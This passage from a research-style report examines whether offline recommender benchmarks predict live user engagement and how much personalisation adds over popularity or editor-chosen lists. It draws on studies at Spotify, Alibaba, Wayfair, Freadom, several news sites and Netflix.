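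Comparing scores from different papers can't replace testing the methods together. PCTM's scores on the three Amazon datasets are 64 to 71% higher than those reported in the TIGER paper, but Petrov and colleagues warn against treating this as a real win for their method, because TIGER has no official code and nobody can confirm that the two methods were tested in the same way. RecBench's code and data are public, so other researchers could add EASE and the pair rules to the benchmark and measure how far the language models lead the best simple method.

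## Do benchmark results predict what happens with live users?

Benchmark results predict live results only loosely. In three of the five studies below that tested the same methods offline and live, the method with the best offline score did not do best with live users. In the other two, the order held, but the live gain was very different from the offline one. Even a fair, well-run offline test can pick the wrong method, so this problem is separate from the untuned baselines and shortcut datasets that distort many benchmarks.

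### Why recorded behaviour misleads

The main flaw of offline tests is that people can click only on what the old system showed them, which researchers call exposure bias. For example, Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PAIR* how LinkedIn's feature for suggesting profiles to visit first picks about 100 candidates and then displays four of them. A profile left out at the first stage can't get a click, so a new method gets no credit offline for finding it.

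Suppose a site has two articles, A and B. The old system showed A on 900 of 1,000 visits, and 90 visitors clicked it (10%). It showed B on the other 100 visits, and 20 visitors clicked it (20%). An offline test hides the clicks and scores each method on how many it predicts. A method that always picks A predicts 90 of the 110 clicks, or 82%, and a method that always picks B predicts 18%. With live users, always showing B would get twice as many clicks as always showing A.

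Popularity ranking gains the most from this, because the most-clicked items are often the ones the site displayed most. It would still have an advantage offline if the old system had shown every item equally, because an offline test gives the same credit for predicting what someone would have done anyway as for a suggestion that would have changed their behavior. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, point out that popular items are usually accurate recommendations but have little effect, because people have already seen them elsewhere.

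### Correcting for what the old system showed

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. It gives a recorded click more weight if the new method would show that item more often than the old one did, and less weight if it would show the item less often:

estimated reward per visit = mean of [reward × (new method's probability of showing the item / old method's probability of showing it)]

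Here the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and the mean covers every recorded visit. Suppose a new method would show A on 20% of visits and B on 80%:

| | Old probability | Clicks | New probability | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.9 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 20 |
| Article B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 160 |

The weighted clicks add up to 180 over 1,000 visits, so the estimated click rate is 18%. This matches the direct calculation, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%. The old system's rate was 11%.

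The method becomes unstable when the old system rarely showed an item that the new one favours. If the old system had shown B on only 10 of the 1,000 visits, each click on B would have a weight of 80. The expected two clicks would again give an estimate of 18%. But there is an 11% chance of no clicks, which would give 2%, and a 12% chance of four or more, which would give at least 34%. Analysts often cap the weights to limit these swings, but this can make the estimate far too low. With a cap of 10, two clicks on B would give only 4%.

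If the old system never showed B, the logs contain no responses to B to reweight. Many live systems always show the same top items in a given situation, so most of their probabilities of showing an item are 0 or 1, and the correction cannot work.

A site can avoid the problem by showing random items to some visitors, but with a large catalogue, each item gets few of those visits. Maksai and colleagues used data from the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, where one recommender had picked stories at random from about 200 candidates. They kept only the events in which the method under test would have made the same first recommendation, which left 266 of 55,587. The click rate estimated from those 266 followed the real rate fairly well. But the site displayed three stories at a time, and 200 candidates allow about 8 million lists of three, so almost no recorded list would match a new method's list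 exactly. The team's estimates of clicks on the third story alone had little relation to the real clicks, because a click on the third story also depends on the two above it.

### Two news sites

The best-known reversal also comes from swissinfo.ch, where recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst with live users (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, 2014). Garcin's doctoral thesis, *Aggregating Information from the Crowd* (2014), gives the details.

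The offline test used 227,831 clicks on 28,525 stories, collected over three weeks when the site had no automatic recommender. After each click, a method picked three stories and scored a hit if the visitor's next click was on one of them. Popularity ranking had the highest hit rate, and random selection had the lowest, at close to 1%. Between them was a context tree, a learned method that stores the sequences of stories visitors have read and predicts the next story from the current visit, so it can personalise without a login.

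In the live test, the site randomly assigned each visit to popularity ranking, random stories or the context tree. After a week of gathering data, the team measured clicks for two weeks. Popularity ranking had a click rate below 7% at every visit length. On visits of three to five articles, visitors clicked 8.9% of random recommendations and 10.8% of the context tree's. On visits of six to ten articles, they clicked 9.7% and 13.1%, which is the 35% improvement that the paper reports. Over all visits, the context tree beat random stories by 11%.

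Garcin attributes the reversal to the popular stories already being on the front page. The offline records therefore contained many clicks on them, but people who had seen them there did not want them again at the bottom of an article. The records and the live test also came from different periods, and Garcin suspects that reading habits changed in between, so the front page may not account for the whole reversal.

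Offline tests don't account for page layout, but the recommendations' position on the page mattered more than the choice of method. On pages with news agency reports, a box at the top right had 2.25 times the click rate of a box at the bottom. The top box held six stories and the bottom one three, so the wider choice may explain some of the difference.

Popularity ranking can work well with live users. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, review live tests on news sites, including the NewsREEL contest, in which researchers' systems supplied recommendations. Simple strategies based on popularity and recency were often hard to beat there on click rate.

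A more recent test at the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet found a milder reversal, in which a simple rule won offline and a neural network won live. The rule, described in *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026), scores an article by how much it resembles those the reader has clicked, then lowers the score as the article ages. Resemblance is the similarity of the two texts, plus 1 if they are in the same category. At the best setting, an article's score halves about every 46 hours. The rule has two adjustable numbers and is not itself trained, although it uses a language model to measure text similarity. The neural network, NRMS, has 323,152 parameters.

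The offline test used the site's public benchmark, built from over 37 million records of what readers saw and clicked. The rule reached an AUC of 63.8%, against 62.5% for NRMS and 59.7% for popularity ranking. In a six-day live test in November 2024, readers clicked 4.33% of NRMS's recommendations, 4.19% of the rule's and 2.96% of those from popularity ranking. Popularity ranking came last in both tests, about four points of AUC behind the rule offline and with a 29% lower click rate live.

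Kruse and colleagues think the rule lost its lead because most of the offline records came from the front page, where freshness matters a lot, while the live recommendations appeared further down. The rule's top five articles typically spanned about 10 hours from newest to oldest, compared with nearly 21 hours for NRMS. If so, each test's result may have been accurate for the part of the page it covered.

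### A public broadcaster's video platform

*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared three personalised methods on ARD Mediathek, the video platform of Germany's largest public broadcaster. The simplest method did best with live users after ranking last in offline tests. The three were a nearest-neighbour method, matrix factorisation and Mult-DAE, a neural network that learns to restore missing parts of a user's viewing history. All three learn from behaviour, so the comparison is mainly about size and complexity. The team tuned each method with 20 trials.

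The live test ran for two weeks in spring 2025 with 109,318 registered users. Two small groups got recommendations without personalisation, either random programmes or a list chosen by editors:

| Method | Offline NDCG@10 | Live click rate | Live playback rate | Share of recommendations from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% | 79.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% | 80.8% |
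| Mult-DAE | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% | 84.2% |
| Editors' list | not tested | 1.20% | 32.7% | 98.0% |
| Random | not tested | 0.95% | 36.8% | 44.5% |

The playback rate is the average share of a programme that people watched once they had started it. The nearest-neighbour method had a significantly higher playback rate than the other two personalised methods, though Hauck and colleagues call the effect modest. Click rates did not differ significantly among the three. Mult-DAE's 5% offline lead therefore brought no measurable live advantage. The evidence that the nearest-neighbour method was better overall is weaker, partly because the playback rate can rise when people start shorter programmes, and the team did not report total viewing time.

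Offline accuracy rose with the share of very popular programmes that a method recommended. This would be expected if offline tests favour popular items, but three methods are too few to establish a pattern. The rules that ARD applied to every list in the live test may also help explain why offline and live results differed. They removed programmes the user had already watched and replaced later episodes of a series with the first, so users did not see exactly what the models had ranked.

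The editors' list did badly partly because nobody updated it during the two weeks, so the gap between it and the personalised methods was larger than it would have been if editors had kept the list current.

### Where the offline winner also won live

The benchmark ranking held with live users in a study of new videos on ShareChat, an Indian social media platform that receives about 2 million new posts a day. To deal with cold start, the recommender gives each new post a starting list of numbers. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) compared three ways of choosing those numbers: drawing them at random, taking the average for successful posts in the same genre, and using MEMER, a learned model that works from the video's images, sound and text.

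Offline, the team tested how well each method predicted whether someone would watch a video almost to the end. Random numbers scored an AUC of 0.500, the same as guessing, the genre average scored 0.605, and MEMER, the learned model, scored 0.631. MEMER also beat the genre average in live use. People watched 28.7% of new videos almost to the end with MEMER, against 26.3% with the genre average. Likes, shares and other engagement per view were 46% higher, at 0.0145 against 0.0099. The live results don't include random numbers, so whether the genre average would beat them live is untested.

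Two features of this test probably helped the offline result hold with live users. ShareChat guarantees every new post a minimum number of views, so the old system had less effect on which posts appeared in the records. The offline target, watching almost to the end, was also one of the live measures.

Saket and colleagues also had to guard against a flaw in ordinary A/B tests. Guaranteed views come out of a shared budget, so a version of the recommender that favours romance videos takes views away from other genres in a way that could not continue once every user had it. The team therefore split the new posts as well as the users, and each group of users saw only its own set.

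LinkedIn's new method, PAIR, also beat the company's existing one in both tests, but by much less in the live test. Offline, it raised the score for the top 100 candidates by 56%, from 0.288 to 0.450. Live, it raised the click rate by 7.5% and the share of Premium subscribers who stayed by 2.1%. PAIR improves only the first of the two stages, and the second still chooses which four profiles people see, which may explain much of the difference. Generative recommenders have also tended to produce much smaller gains live than offline.

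Companies have more reason to publish live tests that their new system won than ones it lost, so published results probably make offline tests look better at predicting live results than they are.

### How closely do the gains match?

The broadest evidence from a single company comes from the travel site Booking.com. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reviewed about 150 models that the company had used with customers. Hacklines' *Paper Summary* gives one of the review's six lessons as "offline model performance is just a health check", meaning that a good offline score shows that a model does roughly what its builders intended, but not how much business it will bring in. Booking.com still found machine learning valuable, as the summary *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) notes. The company's results, which come from models that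 had already succeeded, are evidence against using offline scores to decide which improvements are worth making.

Earlier comparisons of offline and live results are mixed. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) cites one study in which offline tests ranked methods in a similar order to live ones, with some exceptions. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017), a thesis on recommending academic papers, found only a "mediocre" correlation. Its recommendations did better for anonymous users than for registered ones in offline tests, but worse in live use.

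Offline measures other than accuracy can help predict live results. Maksai and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender's live click rate would change through the day from several offline measures of its lists. On the swissinfo.ch data, accuracy alone predicted the click rate about 10% worse than assuming it never changed. The error fell to well under half when they added measures of how varied, unexpected and widely spread the recommendations were. However, the formula had to be fitted to live results and differed by site and method, so it can reduce the number of live tests a site needs but can't replace the first one.

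### Which offline comparisons say something about engagement?

An offline comparison is most informative when the records include a fair number of showings of the items each method would pick, and when the offline score measures the behaviour that matters to the service live. Under these conditions, a large gap between methods is a good reason to run a live test, but it predicts the size of the live gain poorly. A gap of a few percent between well-tuned personalised methods, like the one at ARD, is almost no help in predicting which will engage people more. Comparisons with popularity ranking are unreliable when the site already displays its popular items prominently.

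Most public benchmarks of reviews and ratings fail the first condition. They record what people bought or rated but not what the shop or website showed them, so researchers cannot calculate the probabilities that inverse propensity weighting requires. EASE's narrow lead over the best neural model on the Netflix ratings is therefore no evidence that Netflix members would watch more with EASE.

Researchers outside the large services will probably keep relying on offline tests because they cannot check how a company ran its A/B tests, as Hidasi and Czapp (2023) argue in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. A service with its own users can use offline scores to find broken models and choose a shortlist for live testing. The shortlist should include a simple method even if it scores slightly lower. ARD would have dropped the nearest-neighbour method that did best with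 live users if it had judged on offline accuracy alone.

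## How much engagement does personalisation add over one list for everyone?

Personalised lists beat popular or hand-picked ones in most randomised live experiments, but by very different amounts. On the changed list itself, the gain ranged from about 4% more clicks on one slot of a German news homepage to sales five times as high on Alibaba's home page. Gains across more of the service were smaller, between about 5% and 29%, because people could also find things in other ways, and some did so when the list was poor. The main experiments ran between 2017 and 2021, and a 2026 study follows one of them through five months of normal use.

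### Personalised lists against popular items

In spring 2019, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of its home page for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast there (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked from each person's music listening and demographic details. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country. The lists stayed the same throughout the two-week test.

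The personalised group streamed 28.9% more podcasts than the group shown the popular list, or about 9.9 streams per 100 users against 7.7. Streams that began on the home page rose by 55.8%, and streams from the rest of the app by 10.5%. The whole gain came from people trying podcasts for the first time. Personalisation led 36% more people to stream at least one podcast, but those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer than they would have with the popular list. Spotify hid the shelf once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment mostly measured how well each list got people started. Because it counted only podcast streams, it is unclear whether the new podcast listeners spent more time on Spotify in total.

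Individual listeners' choices became narrower on average. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a person's streams are spread more evenly over more categories. Someone who streams comedy and news equally scores 0.69, while someone who streams only comedy scores 0. Among people who streamed anything, the average score was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Part of that gap could arise because the two shelves attracted different people, but the score also fell among people who, by the team's estimate, would have listened under either version. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another, and the most popular shows took a smaller share of all streams.

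The popular list in this experiment was already partly personalised, with up to 204 versions for different combinations of six age bands, 17 countries and two genders. The 28.9% is therefore the gain from replacing group lists with individual ones, and the gain over a single worldwide top ten would probably have been larger. The experiment also replaced simple counts with a neural network, and a much smaller personalised model might have achieved the same gain.

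*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in summer 2019 on 555,800 customers who opened its shopping app. For a random part of them, the home page stopped using personal data such as demographics and past clicks and purchases, so the same algorithm relied mostly on how popular each product was. These customers clicked 1.1% of the recommended products they saw, against 4.5% with personal data, according to *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school, reports that removing personal data cut home-page product views by 33.6% and the value of sales by 81.1%, which means the personalised home page sold 5.3 times as much as the one based on popularity.

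Yuan and colleagues found that customers shown the popular list bought 6.4% more through the search bar, which recovered 52.8% of the sales lost from recommendations. In the paper's units, sales per customer from recommendations fell from 1.363 to 0.257, a loss of 1.106, while sales from search rose by 0.584. If 0.584 was a 6.4% rise, sales from search had been about 9.1 per customer, far more than from recommendations. Personal data therefore raised combined sales by roughly 5%, from about 10.0 to about 10.5 per customer.

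Two features of the test limit what a shop can conclude from it. It lasted only seven hours, as Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) point out in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, so customers had no time to give up on the home page or come back and buy later. The popular list was also poor. The number of products on display fell from about 4 million to 280,000, and the top 1,000 received almost 90% of the views. Furniture and groceries appeared about four times as often as before, while clothing appeared 90% less often. A shop that showed popular women's clothes to women and popular men's clothes to men, much as Spotify did with podcasts, would presumably have lost less.

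Newer customers, women and people in smaller cities and towns cut their browsing and buying the most, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the study from USC Marshall, where Sun then worked. Experienced customers probably coped better because they knew how to find products without the home page.

Korganbekova and Zuber ran a far longer test at Wayfair, an American online furniture shop, covering 9 million customers from January 2020 to December 2021. When customers browsed a category such as dining chairs, one group saw the bestsellers first, and the other saw products ranked by their own browsing history. The 50 best-selling dining chairs had a median position of 74th in the personalised ranking, on the second page.

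Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category, and revenue rose. These results are more persuasive than clicks, because a customer may click on an eye-catching chair, buy it and then return it as unsuitable. The results probably understate the effect of personalisation on the customers it reaches, because both groups saw the same bestsellers on their first visit, when Wayfair knew nothing about them, and the site never recognised about 24% of dining-chair shoppers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, describes a similar experiment at a large online retailer, in which personalised rankings led customers to search more and buy more than bestseller rankings did.

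### Personalised lists against editors

Editors can notice things that don't show up in past click counts, but they choose for a typical reader. The gain from a personalised list over an editor-picked one depends heavily on how good and current the editors' choices are.

*Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) compared personalised recommendations with shared lists on Freadom, an app of short illustrated stories for Indian children learning to read English. The experiment randomly assigned 7,750 children who each had at least 60 earlier interactions with stories, a history that only about 15% of the app's users had. For two weeks from 22 July 2021, the app's "Recommended Story" section showed one group stories that editors had chosen for everyone in a school grade, and showed the other group 15 stories that a matrix factorisation model had ranked for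 each child.

The team gave a child 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting one and 0.3 for opening its description. The average score in the section was 0.45 with personalisation and 0.28 without, a 60% gain. Across the whole app, the averages were 4.32 and 3.79, a 14% gain. The estimated time children spent on stories they finished over the two weeks was 15.2 minutes with personalisation and 12.7 without, a 20% gain.

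Those percentages are uncertain because most of the children were barely active. Only 3,023 opened the app during the experiment, and 525 viewed a story in the section. The margins of error run from about 27% to 93% for the section and from roughly zero to 28% for the whole app. The app-wide gain of 0.52 points is also three times the section's gain of 0.17, which would mean children read more in sections that had not changed. A good personalised story may have led them to keep reading, but chance could also explain much of the difference, since no other popular section showed a significant difference on its own.

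Part of the gain clearly came from personalisation. Children who had mostly read less popular stories gained 0.33 points in the section, while the rest gained 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the stories shown most often in the personalised version were also read more than those shown most often in the editors' version, so the model had found some widely liked stories that the editors' lists had missed. An ordinary popularity ranking could have found those too. In tests on past data, a model that used only each story's popularity and each child's general activity level had an error just 6% larger than matrix factorisation. The team did not try the popularity ranking on a third group of children, but the personalised version's gain over it would probably have been smaller than 60%.

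The editors at a German news site were much harder to beat. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment on the site, one of the country's largest, with over 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, each visit to the homepage randomly got either the editors' page or a version in which an algorithm chose the article in the fourth slot. The algorithm combined the reader's past clicks with what everyone else was reading. It could choose only from the roughly 80 articles already on the homepage, and its typical choice came from about ten places further down.

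Over all visits, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks with the algorithm than with the editors. When the team compared each reader's visits under the algorithm with the same reader's visits under the editors, the slot got about 4% more clicks with the algorithm. The results differ because many readers came only once or twice, and the algorithm knew almost nothing about them. These readers count fully in the overall average but contribute little or nothing to the comparison within readers. A site that switched everyone to the algorithm should therefore expect a similar small loss, while a site that used it only for regular readers could expect a gain.

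The editors also did better than the algorithm when the news was surprising. Clicks on politics articles in the slot fell under the algorithm on days with unexpected turns in the talks to form a German government in early 2018, and clicks on sports articles fell when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. The algorithm learned from past clicks, which were a poor guide on such days. Kizielewicz (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, a university summary of the study's final version, reports that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than newer ones, and that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. Such a combination would leave the slot to editors for new readers and on big news days.

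Readers might also have clicked more just because they liked getting something "personal". The team tested this in a separate online experiment with 1,413 people by labelling a randomly chosen article "Recommended for you". The label made no difference to clicks, so the gain in the main experiment probably came from the articles themselves.

These news editors kept changing their page through the day, and the gap between them and the algorithm was far smaller than at ARD Mediathek, where personalised lists got about three times the click rate of a stale editors' list.

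### How much does the recommender need to know about a person?

The news experiment also measured how the algorithm's results changed as readers made more visits. For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editors' choice got more clicks. The algorithm's choice began to get more at about five visits, and by 50 visits it got 18.5% more. After that, the advantage stayed roughly level, even among the most frequent readers, who had made over a thousand visits.

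Almost all the value came from the reader's own history. Without that history, the algorithm relied on what other people were reading and did worse than the editors. Data from more readers helped only a little. On days after the site had drawn a larger audience, the algorithm did better for new readers with typical tastes but no better for readers with unusual tastes, because the average reader's clicks are a poor guide to what they will read.

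| Reader's tastes | Extra clicks per 100 visits with little history | Extra clicks per 100 visits with a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the average reader's | 0 | 0.75 |
| Far from the average reader's | −1 | 0.5 |

The slot normally got about 2.7 clicks per 100 visits, so these are sizeable changes. Readers with typical tastes always gained more from the algorithm, but there was more to learn about the others' tastes. At Freadom, children with unusual tastes gained most, most likely because the app admitted only children with at least 60 interactions, so the model already had data on their tastes when the experiment began.

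This algorithm estimated how much a reader liked each of several hundred narrow topics, then picked an article from the favourite. A few dozen visits are enough to find someone's favourite topics, which is probably why the gains flatten at about 50 visits. A model that also learned from the order and timing of clicks might keep improving for longer, so the plateau may not apply to other recommenders.

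Recommendations based on old data quickly got worse. In the first six days of January 2018, a programming error made the system look for readers' clicks in January 2017, where it found none, so it relied on data from December 2017. Over those six days, the algorithm's choice got 11% fewer clicks than the editors', and the gap widened each day. Readers with long histories were less affected.

A recommender needs a longer browsing history at a furniture shop than at a news site. Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each customer's browsing, to imitate a privacy rule in Apple's Safari browser that can erase a site's tracking files after a week without a visit. The accuracy of its predictions fell by almost half. Half of all return visits by people looking for dining chairs come eight or more days after the previous visit, so a shop that kept only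 seven days of data would often have no record of a returning customer. News readers visit far more often, and a site can relearn their interests within days.

### Do the gains last?

In the weeks after Spotify's experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This is weak evidence about long-term use, because Spotify first removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent place. It does suggest that two weeks of well-chosen podcasts had not created a habit that lasted without the recommendations.

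At Freadom, the gains from personalisation grew when the company put the system into normal use. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) covers five months of deployment. The researchers could no longer assign children at random, so they used the rule that only children with enough history received personalised stories. Children just above and just below that threshold should be much alike, apart from what the app shows them, so a jump in reading at the threshold is a fair estimate of the effect of personalisation on children near it. For children who began receiving personalised stories during deployment, the effect was 2.5 times the one in the experiment.

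This is unusual, as programmes that do well in a trial tend to do worse when organisations expand them. But the two estimates come from different children. Many children in the experiment had used the app heavily for a long time, while those near the threshold have only just qualified, and the gains were largest in a child's first weeks of personalised stories. The model's predictions of how well its suggestions would suit each child fell sharply as the child used up the best matches. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories limited the app more than the quality of the algorithm did. Freadom showed about 2,200 different stories in a typical week around the time of the experiment, but many were too easy, too hard or too dull for any one child.

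The results of the two Freadom studies are consistent if a child's reading history and exposure to personalised stories have opposite effects on the gain from personalisation. A longer history gives the model more information about the child, which is why heavy users gained more in the 2021 experiment. But each personalised story a child reads also leaves one fewer good match in the catalogue. A service that adds thousands of items a day would run out of good matches later than an app with a fixed library.

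### Why the lifts differ so much

| Experiment | The list it replaced | Gain where the list changed | Wider gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2019 | Popular products | Sales 5.3 times as high | About 5%, home page and search together |
| Freadom, 2021 | Editors' picks for each school grade | 60% | 14%, whole app |
| Spotify, 2019 | Popular podcasts by gender, age and country | 56% | 29%, all podcast streams |
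| German news site, 2017–18 | Editors' choice, updated through the day | −1% over all visits, 4% within readers | Other slots also gained once the algorithm knew the reader |

The largest figures are not typical. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which most published live tests found single-digit gains over popularity ranking. In their own test, they switched off personal data entirely, because ordinary tests change too little to show how shoppers respond. Netflix's estimate of its advantage over popularity ranking, covered in the next section, also comes from a service with a large catalogue.

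Personalisation seems to add much more when the catalogue is large. Alibaba has about two billion listings, and a single list can show only a tiny fraction of them. On the news site, the algorithm could only reorder about 80 articles, which a keen reader could scroll through in a minute. But a large catalogue raises the overall gain by much less when people can search it, as Alibaba's customers did.

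Variety of tastes also helps explain the differences. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested this in an online experiment in which participants earned money by choosing well and could see average ratings. When everyone's tastes were alike, the ratings raised earnings. When tastes differed, average earnings stayed the same, and money shifted towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings favoured. A bestseller list carries the same risk, since it reflects the tastes of whoever bought first or bought most. Wan, Kumar and Li, in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, provide some supporting evidence from retail. They showed or hid recommendations at random on a mid-sized American retailer's product pages, and found that the recommendations helped customers more in categories where tastes varied more. But everyone who looked at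 a given product saw the same recommendations, and the comparison group saw no list at all, so this result is about recommendations in general, not personalisation.

The quality of the list that personalisation replaced probably matters at least as much. Alibaba's list of popular items showed furniture and groceries to people shopping for clothes, and the personalised page beat it several times over. Attentive news editors got more clicks than an algorithm among new readers, and even among readers with 50 or more earlier visits the algorithm got only about 18.5% more clicks than the editors. At the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet, a neural network got 46% more clicks than popularity ranking in 2024. A simple rule that matched articles to each reader's past clicks got 42% more, so nearly all of the gain came from using readers' interests rather than from the larger model.

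These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in catalogue, audience, duration and measure. To find out what personalisation is worth, a service can add a third group to its own test and show those users the most popular items for their age group, country or language. These lists take almost no work to produce, and the personalised version's gain over them is a better measure of what individual data add than its gain over a single bestseller list.

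## How much has Netflix gained from each generation of its recommender?

Netflix's researchers estimate from a simulation that members are about 14% more likely to play something on a given day than they would be if everyone got the same list of popular titles. Matrix factorisation, a basic kind of personalisation that Netflix relied on around 2015, would deliver about two thirds of that gain, and a decade of later models adds the remaining 4% or so. In a live experiment in early 2025, 60 days of improvements to the recommender raised the number of days on which members played something by 0.21%.

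Netflix has rebuilt its recommender several times. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), the company offered $1 million in 2006 to whoever could improve its recommendations by 10%, and a team won in 2009 with an approach based on matrix factorisation. Netflix adopted deep learning in the second half of the 2010s, and in 2026 it tested a single transformer that generates the whole home page.

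### A model of what members would have watched anyway

A good recommender shows people titles they were already likely to watch, so counting plays of recommended titles exaggerates its effect. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of choice to separate the effect of recommendations from members' existing tastes. The model was fitted to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American members in February and March 2025, when the catalogue held about 7,000 titles.

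In the model, a member either plays one title on a given day or plays nothing. Each title gets a score, and the member picks the option with the highest score:

u_ijt = A_it · B_j + Σ_r β_jr × [title j is in area r of the page] + ε_ijt

u_ijt is the score of title j for member i on day t. As in matrix factorisation, B_j describes the title, A_it describes the member's tastes that day, and their product is the taste match. The model works out A_it from the member's viewing history, so tastes can shift over time. The bracket equals 1 if the title appears in area r of the home page and 0 otherwise, and β_jr is the bonus the title gets for appearing there. The three areas are the large banner at the top, the first five titles in each of the first five rows, and the first ten titles in each of the first ten rows. ε_ijt is a random term. Playing nothing has a score of zero plus a random term.

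If v_j is the score of title j without the chance term, the probability of playing title j is exp(v_j) / (1 + the sum of exp(v) over all titles).

An invented catalogue of two titles shows how this works. Suppose a member's taste match is −1 for a drama and −2 for a comedy, and a recommendation adds a bonus of 1:

| | Plays the drama | Plays the comedy | Plays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
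| Netflix recommends the comedy | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Netflix recommends the drama | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% |

Recommending the comedy raises the chance that the member plays it by about 12 points, but 3 of those points come from plays the drama would have had, so the chance that the member plays anything rises by only 9. Recommending the drama, which suits this member better, raises the chance of any play by about 20 points with the same bonus.

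Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the bonuses using the randomness that Netflix adds to its home pages to learn what people like. Members with the same history therefore see somewhat different titles, and the researchers can measure the effect of showing a title by comparing what these members play.

The team then checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed each of eight groups of about a million members more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows or films, and fewer of the others. When Netflix shows a title less, some members who would have played it choose something else and others play nothing. The team had fitted the model only to members whose pages had not changed. They measured where the lost plays went in the experiment and compared this with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.86, and the predictions accounted for 73% of the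 variation.

This is good evidence that the model captures how members switch between titles, but weaker evidence about replacing the whole recommender. The experiment changed pages about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, whereas a home page of random titles would be a far larger change.

### Three simulated replacements

Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to simulate what members would do if Netflix filled the recommended positions in simpler ways. They kept the number of recommendations the same and left out titles a member had already watched. They also left the "Continue Watching" row, where members resume a series or film, unchanged.

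| Recommender | Chance of playing anything on a given day | Concentration of viewing (HHI) | Inequality of viewing (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles, same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

If the system Netflix was using in 2025 scores 100, matrix factorisation scores 96, the popular list 88 and random titles 84. The largest gain, about 9%, is from the popular list to matrix factorisation, which adds personalisation and learning from individual behaviour. The 2025 system, which adds larger models and more information about each member, scores about 4% higher than matrix factorisation.

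The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing. One divided by the index gives the effective number of titles, which is the number of equally watched titles that would produce the same concentration. If ten titles each had a tenth of the viewing, the index would be 0.1 and the effective number would be 10. The popular list would cut the effective number of titles by about 30%, and matrix factorisation would cut it by about 27%. The Gini coefficient, which compares the shares of every pair of titles, would hardly change, probably because most of the catalogue gets little viewing under any system.

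Netflix's newer models have increased the variety of viewing more than they have increased engagement. Matrix factorisation comes within 4% of the current system on daily plays, but it concentrates viewing almost as much as a list of the most popular titles. Random recommendations spread viewing only slightly more widely than the current system and lead to far fewer plays.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

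A title does far better among the members to whom Netflix recommends it than among average members who do not see it recommended. Zielnicki and colleagues split that difference into three parts. Selection accounts for 51.3% and would exist without any recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already like that kind of title. Exposure, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average member, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting, the additional effect on the people Netflix picks, who respond more strongly than average, accounts for the remaining 41.9%.

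As a rough example based on the study's averages, if 10 in every 10,000 average members would play a title on a given day without a recommendation, about 30 would play it with one. Among the members Netflix picks to receive the recommendation, about 160 in 10,000 would play the title without it and about 300 with it. So roughly half of those 300 plays would have happened anyway, and some of the others replace plays of other titles.

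Under matrix factorisation the three parts are about equal, so the current system is better at finding people a recommendation will sway. Targeting matters most for moderately popular titles, because hits appeal to nearly everyone and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people to target well.

The size of the targeting part depends on the assumption that the bonus for a given title and position is the same for every member, so people respond differently only because their tastes and options differ. In this kind of model, a fixed bonus multiplies small probabilities by about the same factor, which automatically adds more plays among people who already liked the title. If members also differ in how readily they follow recommendations, the true split could be different.

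### Share of use and added value

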